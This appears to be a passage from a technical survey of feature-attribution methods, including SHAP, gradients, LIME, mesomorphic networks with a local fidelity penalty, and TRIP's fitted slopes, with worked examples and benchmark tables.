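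A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the reference distribution is between one half and 1. However, how often the signs differ also depends on the reference mean, which the stated conditions leave out. With n = 2, a reference mean of zero and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. If the reference is always 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

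#### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test samples per dataset, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature within 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running the network on altered samples.

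SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but were also close to chance on images. Their better tabular results make sense because both questions are about small changes, over which networks trained on simple tables may be nearly linear. SHAP's poor results do not mean that it fails at dividing a prediction among the input features, which is a different task.

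The theorem does not apply to the subspace fit because the fit's contributions are not complete. With a narrow kernel, the fit's coefficients are close to the gradient, which gives the correct direction for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a group of ten features with over 90% reliability, if the model's slope is never steeper than 1. This is much easier with a TRIP model, because raising a feature moves the sample along its loading arrow, so one only has to evaluate h along a line. In the worked example, lowering feature 2 reduces the output until the feature reaches −0.75, and after that the output rises again. With two axes, a user can see such a turning point in the contour plot without computing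 any attribution.

#### Complexity hides behind small samples

Günther and colleagues find related limits for other reasons. They prove that SHAP values do not narrow down what the model could be if it is a decision tree of unlimited depth, even though SHAP seems less local than the gradient because it averages over inputs far from the sample. The SHAP values at a sample depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the sample. A deep enough tree can isolate those inputs in tiny regions and behave in almost any way elsewhere. If the tree's depth is limited, SHAP values become informative.

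Gradients can poorly describe even a nearly linear function. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope at zero is 11. Averaging the slope over a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 1, which describes the function better. A subspace fit of moderate width would also give a slope of about 1, as would SmoothGrad. This is a good reason not to make the kernel as narrow as the data allow.

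### Networks that output their own weights

The interpretable mesomorphic networks mentioned at the start need no approximation, because an ordinary neural network at their core outputs a set of linear weights for each sample. The prediction is

f(x) = w₀(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ(x)xⱼ

In classification, each class has its own weights. The products wⱼ(x)xⱼ are the contributions, and their sum plus the intercept w₀(x) equals the score exactly.

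The trouble is that many sets of weights give the same score. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* gives an example in which the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x = (2, 4) the correct prediction is 14. The weights (1, 3) produce it, and so do (7, 0), since 7 · 2 = 14. A flexible core can output

w₁(x) = (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁, w₂(x) = 0

and be right for every sample where x₁ is not zero, while the explanation denies that x₂ has any effect. If x₂ rises from 4 to 5, the prediction correctly rises to 17. It does so because w₁ changes from 7 to 8.5, and the explanation of the original sample contains no sign of that.

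Mesomorphic networks are usually trained with a penalty on the total size of the weights. As the mesomorphic paper argues, this penalty makes the problem worse. Among weights that give the same output at this sample, it favours (0, 3.5), which puts everything on the feature with the largest value and is just as wrong as (7, 0). It does not favour (7, 0) itself, whose total size is 7, compared with 4 for the true weights. When all the feature values are smaller than 1, it favours putting everything in the intercept.

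#### The local fidelity penalty

The obvious repair is to penalise the difference between the weights and the network's true gradient. But this requires differentiating a derivative during training, which takes a lot of memory and computation, and the gradient itself can be noisy. The 2026 paper therefore compares predictions at nearby points. For each training sample x, the method

1. picks a neighbour x′ from the same class,
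2. chooses a random point x̃ on the line between x and x′,
3. computes the full network's output at x̃, and also the output of x's own linear formula there,
4. adds the squared difference between the two, averaged over several such points, to the training loss.

At the point (2, 5), the formula with weights (7, 0) still predicts 14, while the network's output is 17, so the squared difference is 9. With weights (1, 3), the difference is zero. The procedure resembles LIME's fit, but it happens during training and can change the network as well as the explanation.

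A synthetic test used two features and the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, plus a little noise. The table shows the weights for one test sample, (−0.095, −0.333), with two different cores, a plain multilayer network and the more complex TabResNet.

| | True value | Plain core | Plain core with penalty | TabResNet | TabResNet with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 | 0.0444 | 0.0244 |
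| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.904 |

The true test error is the lowest possible, given the noise. Without the new penalty, the plain core predicted almost as well as possible but put nearly all of the prediction of 0.59 into the intercept. The penalty on size would favour this because both feature values are well below 1. With the new penalty, the weights were nearly correct. These results are for a single sample from one run.

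#### Benchmark results

The paper also reports results on XAI-Bench, a set of artificial problems with known feature effects. The main measure is roughly the mean squared error of the slopes, so lower is better.

| Problem | LIME | SHAP | Mesomorphic | Mesomorphic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Smooth nonlinear | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Step-like | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

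These figures are for TabResNet. With three other cores, the penalty also reduced the error on the step-like problem, but only to between 2.3 and 3.6, compared with 0.13 for TabResNet. The measure also favours the new method, because it is close to what the penalty minimises during training, whereas LIME and SHAP explained a separate TabResNet that was not trained to be locally linear. On measures that compare only the ranking of features, the methods mostly performed alike, except on the step-like problem, where the correlation with the true Shapley values was 0.34 for the ordinary mesomorphic network, 0.81 with the penalty and 0.82 for LIME.

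On seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818, with gains on five of the seven. Infidelity fell close to zero as the penalty's weight increased. The paper describes the accuracy as competitive with the best tree-based methods, which averaged 0.828 and 0.829. But ordinary logistic regression, which has one fixed weight per feature and needs no local explanation, averaged 0.820, so the sample-specific weights did not improve average accuracy over this simpler model. The results have no error bars, and on the two datasets with the most features, the penalty weight chosen by validation was so large that it lowered the test AUC.

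#### Slopes from a finished classifier

TRIP's network does not output weights, so it cannot return (7, 0) in the same way. It outputs a score, and the local fit then measures how that score changes among the neighbours. Applying the same kind of fit to the faulty mesomorphic network, with neighbours in all directions around (2, 4), would give slopes of 1 and 3, because the function is linear whatever weights the network uses to compute it. The gradient would give the same answer. Reading the slopes off a fitted classifier therefore avoids this particular failure without any extra penalty in training.

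The drawback is that TRIP's slopes no longer reproduce the score by construction, so its surrogate can miss the score when h is curved. A mesomorphic network's linear formula is exact at the sample even when its weights are misleading. TRIP's error is at least a sign that the explanation may be unreliable, whereas the exact match in a mesomorphic network gives no such warning.

Neither approach can recover effects that are not visible in the data. Suppose x₂ is always twice x₁. Every neighbour of (2, 4) then lies on one line, along which 7x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ are equal. The weights (7, 0) therefore predict every neighbour perfectly and incur no local fidelity penalty. A less extreme version can arise in any classification task, because the penalty uses only neighbours from the same class. If a class forms a thin curve, as in the spirals, the penalty barely constrains the slope across the curve,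 which is the direction that separates the classes.

With one axis and a large enough reconstruction penalty, TRIP would choose the direction of the line, along which x₂ changes twice as fast as x₁. Its mapped-back coefficients would be (1.4, 2.8), which also give 14 at (2, 4) and correctly describe the classifier that TRIP has learned. But they differ from the true effects of 1 and 3, and no one could detect the difference from samples on the line.
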